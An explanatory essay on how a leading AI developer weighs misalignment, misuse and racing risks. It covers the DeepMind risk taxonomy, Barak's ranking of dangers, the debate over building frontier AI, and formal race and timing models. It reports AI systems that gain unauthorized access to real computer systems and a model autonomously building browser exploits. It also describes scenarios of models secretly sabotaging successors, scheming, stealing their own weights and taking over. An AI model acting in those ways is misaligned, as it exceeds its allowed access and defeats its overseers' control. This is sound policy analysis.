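# Strategy for a leading AI developer facing misalignment and misuse risks

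## What does a leading AI developer have to decide, and which risks pull against each other?

A leading AI developer is the company with the most capable AI system, released or not. At the end of 2026, two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, compete for the lead, with Google close behind. They build large neural networks, programs whose behavior comes from billions of numbers, called *model weights*, that a computer adjusts during training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A leading developer can do harm by moving too fast and building systems that nobody can control, or by moving too slowly and letting a less careful company take the lead. Its choices about access and security also help determine who else can use what it builds, and for what.

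*Scaling* means training more capable models, chiefly by using more computing power. The amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company, before or without release, for example to write the code for its successor. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. The *handoff* is the point at which a company lets AI systems run further development and safety work in place of people. *External deployment* means giving customers or the public access to a model. In November 2026, Anthropic released a single underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can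 use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations working in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

*Misuse* is people deliberately using an AI system to cause serious harm. To test how cheap one kind of misuse has become, Epoch AI's researchers ran an offline experiment with GLM-5.3, an *open-weight* model (anyone can download its weights) from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human help.

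*Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In a mild case, a model follows the letter of an instruction but ignores its obvious purpose. *AI takeover* is the extreme case, in which misaligned AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Boaz Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) retells one such story, the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which each generation of AI agents helps build the next until a badly misaligned generation secretly makes its successor worse. In a *human takeover*, a person or small group uses AI to seize power illegitimately. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, worries about a government that sends AI systems after its political opponents. The AI systems would not leak the plan or resign, as human officials might.

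### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

Safety researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sort severe harms by asking who, if anyone, is the adversary. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, name four areas. (AGI is artificial general intelligence; they have in mind a system that matches the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.)

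- Misuse: the user is the adversary, and instructs the system to do harm that the developer does not want. A hacker might get help in attacking critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the AI system is the adversary, and knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might give confident answers that survive human checking although it has learned that they are wrong.
- Mistakes: there is no adversary. An AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.
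- Structural risks: many people, organizations and AI systems interact badly, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. The drivers are things like incentives and culture.

Sorting the risks matters because they need different remedies. A developer can counter hostile users by vetting customers, monitoring use and training the model to refuse. It needs better oversight during training to counter a hostile system, and limits on what the system can reach in case that oversight fails. The risks also overlap, as in Shah and colleagues' example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help steal its own weights.

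They then confine their work to misuse and misalignment. They leave out AI mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and releasing in stages, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. They leave out structural risks because a developer can do little about them alone; most call for new norms or institutions. This scope is reasonable for a technical plan, but it omits a power grab by the developer's own executives, which would not count as misuse because their definition takes the developer's wishes as the standard.

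For the two areas they focus on, Shah and colleagues want a developer to set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which specified safeguards become required. Companies now include such thresholds in their published safety rules. Shah and colleagues also want the developer to make a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. For misuse, they describe two kinds of safety case. The developer can argue either that the model is unable to do the harm or that its safeguards held when a team of testers, given extra advantages, tried to break them.

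### What the company has to choose

The company must decide whether to train a larger model, whether to use it internally and whether to release it. It must also decide how much of its research to publish, how much to spend on security, and whether to use its *lead*, the time a rival would need to reach its present capability, for safety work. Nobody has measured most of the effects in the table below. Their directions follow from arguments by Shah and colleagues and by Barak, and from reasoning about competition. People in the field dispute several of them.

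| Decision | Misalignment and AI takeover | Misuse | Human takeover | A less careful rival gets ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a larger model | Up: humans find stronger systems harder to supervise | Up, if outsiders get access or steal the weights | Up: whoever controls the model gains more | Down for now, though rivals may hurry |
| Use it internally | Up if flawed systems build their successors; down if they do good safety work | Little change while access stays inside | Up: a few people hold abilities that others lack | Down: the company's research speeds up |
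| Release it widely | Mixed: outsiders find faults, but more copies act in the world | Up through attackers, down through defenders | Down: the press, courts and citizens get the tools too | Mixed: sales pay for research, but rivals can study the product |
| Publish research | Down for safety findings; up for findings that speed scaling everywhere | Up where findings help attackers | Down: outsiders learn what the company can do | Up: rivals catch up sooner |
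| Spend on security | Down: a system has more trouble copying itself out | Down: thieves have more trouble getting the model | Mixed: fewer insiders can take the weights alone, but outsiders see less | Down through less theft, up through slower work |
| Spend the lead on safety | Down, if the work succeeds | Down: defenders gain time | Little direct change | Up: the lead shrinks |

Security spending comes closest to helping with every risk. Among other aims, Shah and colleagues want to reduce the number of people who can access the model weights on their own authority. To do this, a developer has to build and harden interfaces that let researchers do their normal work without handling the weights, which takes engineers away from other projects.

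### Where the risks conflict

Wide release gives the developer feedback from millions of users and gives defenders a strong tool. Attackers get the same tool. In cybersecurity Barak expects the defenders to come out ahead. Software is insecure partly because companies earn money from new features and little from fixing bugs, and partly because hospitals and city halls cannot pay for round-the-clock security staff. Cheap AI labor eases both problems. He concedes that attackers may be quicker to adopt it, and the Firefox experiment suggests the concession is a large one. GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users, so every delay in updating now costs more than it did. (The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.)

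This strengthens the case for giving defenders a head start, but it is a short one. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best downloadable model already scores where the best closed models stood six or seven months earlier. Barak is less sure of the balance between attackers and defenders in biology, where attackers also need materials and equipment. He treats a model's refusals there as a way to gain time for vaccines, early detection of outbreaks and the screening of DNA orders.

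Keeping a model secret prevents outsiders from misusing it, but gives a handful of executives and officials abilities that nobody else has, and that perhaps nobody else has heard of. Barak argues against reserving the best models for internal work and national security. He thinks those are the riskiest uses and that failures in closed settings are more likely to go unnoticed. If a developer trusts a model to train its own successor, it should be able to build safeguards good enough for public release.

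That last step is only partly right. Most of a company's staff are not trying to build a weapon, but among a billion users somebody will be, so a model can be safe enough for internal use and still too dangerous for public release. Barak grants that the two settings invite different attacks. His point about silent failures still stands, because it concerns the model's own faults and who is there to notice them.

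Internal deployment can shorten the time available for safety work while also supplying labor to do it. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that automated research will set off a runaway feedback loop, leaving people very little calendar time to notice problems. They expect that AI may therefore have to take on more of the safety work. Barak pictures the process as a continuous series of agents, Agent(*t*), whose misalignment follows some differential equation. Because a derivative of exactly zero is unlikely, he expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as the agents improve. As a hypothetical example, if each generation passes on 90 percent of its faults, about a third remain after ten generations, but at 110 percent they grow to 2.6 times the original. Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink, which he calls a matter of execution and investment, but he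 also writes that this remains to be seen.

A leading developer must also decide whether to pause for safety work. A pause gives it time to study its present systems before it builds ones that are harder to supervise, but also lets rivals catch up. Barak adds that a pause may not reduce competition, because companies that stop training new models but keep selling the old ones may fight harder for customers before the pause ends.

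Privacy also conflicts with security. Some customers want the developer to promise to keep no record of their use. Such promises protect people from surveillance, but they also stop the developer from seeing that a customer is working on a bioweapon. Barak would let AI monitors, but no humans, read the data, under strict rules about what the monitors may report and how long anyone may keep the data.

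### Which danger an insider ranks highest

Barak's July 2026 essay is one of the few public rankings of these dangers by someone inside a leading company, though he speaks for himself and not for OpenAI. He imagines that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly and asks how it happened. His possible explanations are catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, concentration of power among a few people, a shift of world power toward authoritarian states, and what he calls a "hot mess", in which many lesser harms add up to disaster without any single cause. He thinks the hot mess is the most likely of these if things do go badly, but he is particularly concerned about concentration of power.

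Barak ranks AI takeover lower because of how current models fail. They misread instructions, cheat on a task or pursue it too eagerly, but the failure stays related to the task. They generally do not pretend to work on one thing while covertly pursuing another. As long as this "bounded misalignment" lasts, a developer can use one model to monitor another without much fear that the two will collude. Barak cannot rule out that more capable models will scheme, and he admits that testing for scheming will get harder.

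He worries about concentration of power because lawmakers wrote the limits on government without AI in mind, and because legislatures and courts are adopting AI more slowly than the executive branch they are supposed to check. He would rather give strong models to the courts, legislatures, press and public that oversee the government than rely on AI systems of good character to refuse to help with a power grab. A model inside a classified facility has too little information about the outside world to determine whether it is helping with one, and even if it could, he would not want it deciding when to leak secrets.

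His sketch of a hot mess shows how an attempt to reduce one risk can increase another. Job losses turn the public against AI, terrorists use it in a moderate-sized attack, and the American government panics and bans the general release of new models. The best systems are then used only inside the companies and for national security. China starts a secret program in response, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

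This is one man's guess, and he gives no probabilities. He also favors wide release, which his employer's business depends on. Still, his guess is in tension with DeepMind's plan. Most causes of a hot mess are structural, and Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside as too hard for a developer to fix. If both are right, developers' technical safety work addresses the risks they can reduce, but the most likely disaster would come largely from other risks.

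### Who leads in late 2026, and by how much

A company's freedom in these decisions depends on the size of its lead. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release on November 9, Bogaart and colleagues report, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166. Anthropic's five-point lead is small. Claude Fable 5, which it released in June, scores 161, so the company gained 13 points in five months, a pace that covers five points in about two months.

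OpenAI responded within the month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) ranks those models as the top two on the index, but reports that neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on another test, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance. Which company is ahead therefore depends on the measure.

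Long leads have been rare. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Open-weight models are not far behind. For the best ones available on December 3, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a closed model first reached the same score. The gap was 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's figure of about four months for the average gap.

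All these figures compare public models. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka points out, so outsiders cannot tell how long the real lead is or be certain which company holds it.

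## Should a company worried about these risks build frontier AI at all?

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, partly because he thought it was putting speed and sales ahead of safety. He and several colleagues then founded Anthropic, which builds the same kind of system and, by some measures, the strongest ones. The case for doing this depends on four claims:

- Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not this one does.
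- Some safety research is possible only on the strongest models.
- A careful company at the front can set standards that others copy, and can tell governments what is coming.
- If it gets ahead, it can spend its lead on caution.

### The case for taking part

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) cites access to frontier models as a major reason the company exists. Large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes after sudden, unpredicted changes, so safety results on small models may not carry over. Some safety methods work only on large models. The most serious problems may not appear until systems are close to human ability, and if such systems are very dangerous, somebody needs to have one to prove it.

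Anthropic acknowledged that research done for safety reasons could speed up the release of dangerous technology. To limit this risk, it generally did not publish work on making models more capable. It also kept the first version of its model Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it.

Anthropic wrote that its plans depend on how hard safety proves to be. If existing methods are nearly sufficient, what Anthropic does matters much less. If safety is hard but achievable, its main job is to find and spread safe ways of training powerful systems. If the problem is essentially unsolvable, its job is to gather evidence and raise the alarm so that the world stops building such systems. Anthropic wrote that it should act as if this last case might be true until it had enough evidence to rule it out.

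Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a related case in 2023. He preferred a "playbook" to a plan, because a plan fails unless several things go right. Each play helps a little on its own and a lot if it goes very well. His four plays were alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and a successful but careful AI company.

Even a moderately competitive company worried about these risks could pay for safety research, develop security practices for others to copy, and give cautious people experience that makes them influential elsewhere. With a lead of several months, it could use its AI systems for safety research and to demonstrate the dangers. Karnofsky thought it could do this without speeding up the race much, as long as it released nothing more advanced than its competitors already had.

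He also called this the riskiest of his plays. An AI company can do almost unlimited harm, and he saw no foolproof way to tell whether its leaders deserve trust. His wife is Anthropic's president, a conflict of interest he disclosed, and he later joined the company himself.

### Would powerful AI arrive anyway?

This claim was weaker when people first relied on it. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but its executives did not invest heavily in large language models until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of OpenAI, found that other American and Chinese companies also waited to invest heavily until OpenAI had shown what the money could achieve. Amodei had helped lead OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, so some of the people who later cited the race as a reason to join it had helped start it.

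Anthropic's arrival then made OpenAI hurry. According to a Reuters report of June 2026 carried by Inside Retail, OpenAI had considered a March 2023 launch for a chat assistant. In mid-November 2022 its chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumors of a chatbot at Anthropic and told staff to get one out as fast as possible. ChatGPT appeared two weeks later. If the report is right, the rivalry brought the launch forward by about four months, and the launch set off an investment boom. Anthropic had held back from releasing anything at that point, but the rumor was enough to make OpenAI rush, which counts against Karnofsky's hope that a company can avoid hurrying others by never releasing first.

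The Barrington Hills Observer (2023) describes a long-running pattern in which founders of AI companies said that only they had the morals and skill to keep the technology safe, then quarreled and split off to start new companies, with each split speeding up the competition. Each group can make the same argument for building frontier AI, but at most one of them can be uniquely responsible.

By late 2026, the claim that one company's departure would change little is much harder to dispute. OpenAI's best model roughly matches Anthropic's, and downloadable models are only months behind. If either company closed tomorrow, the best available models would be almost as capable at first, although the other company might feel less pressure. But a company that argues its departure would change nothing because rivals are right behind it cannot easily also argue that it will have a months-long lead to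 use for caution.

Anthropic no longer meets Karnofsky's condition either, because its newest model set a record on release. At least one early investor had understood that the company would not advance the frontier. Some employees have since said that not advancing the frontier was the company's strategy at the time rather than a promise.

### What a place at the frontier provides

*The Checklist*, a plan from inside Anthropic, argues that the company's safety work depends on keeping up with frontier AI development. Too little computing power, a failed training run or a missed change in methods would all damage that work. This is probably true, but the same reasoning would count every advance in capability as safety work, and it sets no point at which the company has advanced far enough.

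Safety researchers also have less need for their own company's models than they did in 2023, because outsiders can now download fairly recent models and study their internals directly. Outsiders still cannot examine the newest systems while developers are using them only in-house, or observe how training shaped them. That is a good reason to have safety researchers inside the leading companies, but a weaker reason to found another one.

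Anthropic itself warns that the most dangerous situation might look like the safe one until very powerful systems exist. Tests on today's models might then reveal too little to prompt a warning. And if models change unpredictably as they get larger, which is part of the case for studying large ones, then building the next one is itself dangerous.

The record on setting standards is better. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to capability thresholds, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable documents within eight months. Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write such frameworks, and 17 Chinese developers made similar commitments, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 12 companies that had published a framework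 by December 2025.

Anthropic cannot take all the credit, because governments were pressing for the same thing. The companies' safety frameworks also vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic at 49 percent on governance, OpenAI at 35, Microsoft at 25 and Amazon at 21, and warned that published commitments may not match what a company does.

A leading developer can also weaken other companies' standards by lowering its own. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026), which dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that the company cited collective action problems. A critique, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a commitment that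 Anthropic cannot.

Companies' influence on governments has also had mixed effects. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over ‘Out-of-Control’ AI Fears* that Amodei and other Anthropic leaders have repeatedly warned about rogue AI and urged the industry to slow down. In 2024, however, Anthropic successfully argued for removing a proposed oversight office from a California bill, SB 1047. It said the office had too vague a mandate and might harm startups and slow innovation. William Saunders, who had spent three years on safety teams at OpenAI, objected that the office would have had no power to impose fines and could have given the state the expertise it lacked.

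These companies also decide what the public learns from them. Before leaving OpenAI, economics researcher Tom Cunningham accused the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging work on AI's harms, according to Futurism.

### Commercial pressure

Karnofsky saw early on how a careful company could talk itself out of caution. Until AI systems become dangerous enough to threaten everyone, its leaders can always argue that they must move fast and raise money now so that they can do good later.

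The pressure has grown since he wrote. Amodei admits that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement in 2024, ArcaMax reports. Both companies prepared to go public in 2026, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Employees who hold equity have a personal stake in the question of whether their company should exist.

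Executives reply that safety and capability do not inherently conflict. They argue that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, although the failures can be worse. They also hope that stronger AI will work out how to make its successors safe. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in 2026 that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

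The executives are right about everyday reliability, which customers pay for. But their reply does not cover safeguards that delay a release while a rival goes ahead. The evidence on whether companies will accept such delays is mixed. Both companies paused some work in 2026 after their models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, so some caution has survived. But on August 28, soon after those incidents, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. And in February, Anthropic gave up the promise that could have caused it to fall behind its rivals.

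### How sure must the company be?

A company that builds frontier AI exposes billions of people to a danger they never agreed to. After resigning from OpenAI, Saunders proposed eight principles in 2024 for anyone in this position, meant to limit the damage when the people following them are mistaken or misled. He had in mind the Manhattan Project physicists, who built the atomic bomb because they feared Hitler would get it first. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, left once it was clear that Hitler would not.

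Saunders argues that a company making high-risk decisions should seek the broadest legitimate authority it can, and should impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He says a company in a race should have an exit strategy, keep accurate intelligence about its rivals, weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the risks of racing, and seriously try the alternatives. He also says people should not give power to anyone they cannot hold accountable, and should notice when they can no longer keep to their own principles. Saunders saw little effort at OpenAI to follow the advice on racing. He gave the company partial credit for one unsuccessful attempt at an alternative, and thought its promise to stop competing and assist a rival was mostly unrealistic.

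Saunders used "overwhelming" to mean that benefits 1.1 times the costs would not justify a risky action, while benefits ten times the costs might. Suppose AI from a careful company has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and AI from a careless one has a 40 percent chance. If the careful company takes part, its chance of building the AI first rises by 20 percentage points, which lowers the total risk by 6 points, a fifth of the 30-point difference. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, adding 3 points of risk, the benefit is twice the cost. Taking part would then pass an ordinary cost-benefit test but not Saunders's stricter one.

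One critic replied that a tenfold margin would stop most honest and responsible companies from ever taking such a risk. The critic suggested asking instead how many people without a financial stake had thought carefully about the decision, and whether they agreed. Another critic wanted the public and outside scientists to see the company's safety case first. Saunders then dropped the tenfold margin for extinction risk in favor of something like 95 percent confidence that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for the decision-maker's own bias.

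The revised test is better because it addresses the calculation's main weakness, which is that nobody can measure how much one company's presence speeds up the others. If the 3 points in the example were really 7, taking part would do net harm. With that much uncertainty, no leading company could honestly claim 95 percent confidence today.

### The view that nobody should build it

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the careful company would probably fail too. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the field understands little about how its systems work and has no robust way to control them. They regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone soon builds superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every strategically important activity.

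If the risk in the example above is instead 90 percent with the careful company and 95 percent with the careless one, the same 20-point shift lowers the total risk by only one point, which is less than the 3 points that haste adds. Much of the dispute over taking part is therefore about how much a developer's care can change the outcome.

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt frontier AI everywhere, and eventually to use it. The halt would last until researchers had justified confidence that they could go on safely, possibly for decades. They judge the risks of losing control and of misuse to be low under a halt and high under today's light regulation. They concede that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy. (The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House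 in September 2026 is far weaker, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) predicts from a formal model that it will not slow the race.)

A company could accept nearly all of this and still keep building frontier AI. Quitting would not stop development worldwide, and Karnofsky argued that most people advancing AI do not share the worry and so would not follow the company's example. That is a fair reply only as long as others refuse to stop, so a company that relies on it should work for a global halt and say in advance what would make it quit alone.

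### Those who left and those who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained new models, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after a combined three years there and at OpenAI. His posts about resigning reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

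He found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest, Ramkumar reports, but concluded that no company can responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. In the interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected racing to eventually force it to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

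Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so his account is limited evidence of how it makes decisions. But he left two months before his shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive unlikely, though he still owns equity in OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic earlier in the year is weaker evidence, since Futurism found that his stated reasons had little to do with the industry.

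Two colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what Coxon wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that concern rises with seniority, and that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. All three consider the danger grave, but they differ over whether a careful person does more good working at a frontier AI company or outside one.

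Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon failed to say what anyone should do. Coxon has since said, in an interview carried by The Bhutanese, that the leading companies should at a minimum agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had come close to the same position two days before Coxon resigned. Pachocki argued that making future AI safe will take more powerful AI, but he called a race toward self-improving models risky and favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

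## How can the danger of going too fast be weighed against the danger of going too slowly?

The earlier arithmetic about joining the race depended on a guess about how much one more company makes the others hurry. Researchers use formal models to try to derive that effect from incentives. In these models, each developer chooses what is best for itself given what the others do, and the modeler calculates how often the race ends in disaster. The models can help identify which facts matter and whether they raise or lower the risk, but they can't provide a real probability of disaster.

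### How competition wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is given a random capability, *c*, equally likely to be any number from 0 to *μ*. It then picks a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

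Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. This is less odd than it sounds, because in 2013 organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to a safe rival. The price is an extra *ε* of disaster risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have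 won anyway. Gain and price balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at total safety if that fraction is more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. More teams make things worse because each is less likely to win, so the danger it adds to its own AI seldom matters to it, while the advantage from undercutting the others stays the same. A larger *μ* makes things better. When teams differ widely in capability, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

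The unexpected result is about information. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas in the paper with *μ* = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

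A weak team that knows only its own capability gambles on safety, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and the enmity between them, *e*. To win, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to compete. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 when enmity is at its maximum (*e* = 1) and 0.6 when it is half that.

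There are exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity between teams is low. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging them, and steering research toward methods that offer little reward for taking risks. They also see some value in keeping capabilities secret, but note that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

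The finding about information is the least secure because it depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. If a narrow lead only improved the odds, a company would gain less by cutting back on safety to stay ahead. Companies that learned they were far apart might also feel less pressure to do so. Still, frontier AI in late 2026 looks uncomfortably like the right-hand column, with several competitors, public test scores and small gaps.

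### When a laggard gambles, and when safety research backfires

In that model each team chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time. Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon, for a decisive advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version carries a larger risk of disaster than deploying one a level below, but a state that reaches level 3 can deploy without risk. A disaster is always worse for a state than losing the race.

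Whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on the laggard. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win with, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. But a laggard that is capable and hates to lose will deploy its best technology at once, because this is its only good chance. If it draws level, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the danger falls. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. This complicates the formula Δ/*e*, in which a bigger lead always makes the race safer. A leading developer also has to consider how its lead will affect what the runner-up does.

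Making the technology safer can also raise the total risk. In one numerical example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If deploying at the limit carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, both states hold back at first. If the risk is between about 17 and 20 percent, the leader deploys a weaker version while the laggard waits. Below that range, both deploy at the limit at every stage. Research that cuts the risk of a single deployment from 21 to 16 percent therefore makes the whole race more likely to end in disaster. Economists call this risk compensation. Cutting the risk much further helps, because both states are already deploying at the limit and can't respond by taking more risk. For the same reason, safety research is more likely to help between bitter enemies than between mild rivals.

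Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they add up to a large one, or work on making the weaker version safer so that states prefer it. In their model, reducing enmity between states is the only change that never increases risk. The main results still hold with a third player, and when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

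This is a preliminary draft about states and weapons. It also assumes that the players settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, so real races could go worse. Unlike these states, AI companies can release a product in stages and must answer to customers and courts. But the worry about risk compensation does not depend on those details. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) raises a similar worry for a different reason: actors who care mainly about their own survival accept bigger gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk. Sharing can also come with conditions. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that gives up the dangerous technology.

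### What waiting costs the living

In the race models, the only drawback of waiting is that somebody else may win. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also counts the deaths that occur in the meantime, about 170,000 a day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for later work.

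His simplest model assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Launching at once raises life expectancy as long as (1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent.

The more useful version asks how long to wait while safety work shrinks the risk. Let *P* be the risk today and *r* the continuous rate at which it falls. Let *d*₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before the launch and *d*₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one. Life expectancy is highest with a delay, in years, of

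(1/*r*) × ln[ *P*(*d*₀ + *r*) / (*d*₀ − *d*₁) ],

or with no delay if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less. Take a risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year. At first, waiting removes about 2 points of risk a year. It also costs each person about a 2 percent chance a year of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. The two nearly cancel, so the best delay is only eight months. If safety work cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, waiting is not worth it. If it halves the risk every year, the best delay is 2.6 years, and at 90 percent a year it is 1.3 years because the work is soon done.

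Bostrom then splits the time into a period before anyone has AGI and a pause between having it and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, then 5 or 10 percent. If AGI were available now with a 20 percent risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years; with a 5 percent risk, it would be under four months. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly toward AGI and be ready to slow down before full deployment.

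His results are fairly stable when safety work is quick, but they depend heavily on people's attitudes when it is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best delay is 29 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good, the best delay returns to zero. If extra years also matter less to people who already have many, it becomes 4.4 years. Nobody knows which of these attitudes humanity has, or should have.

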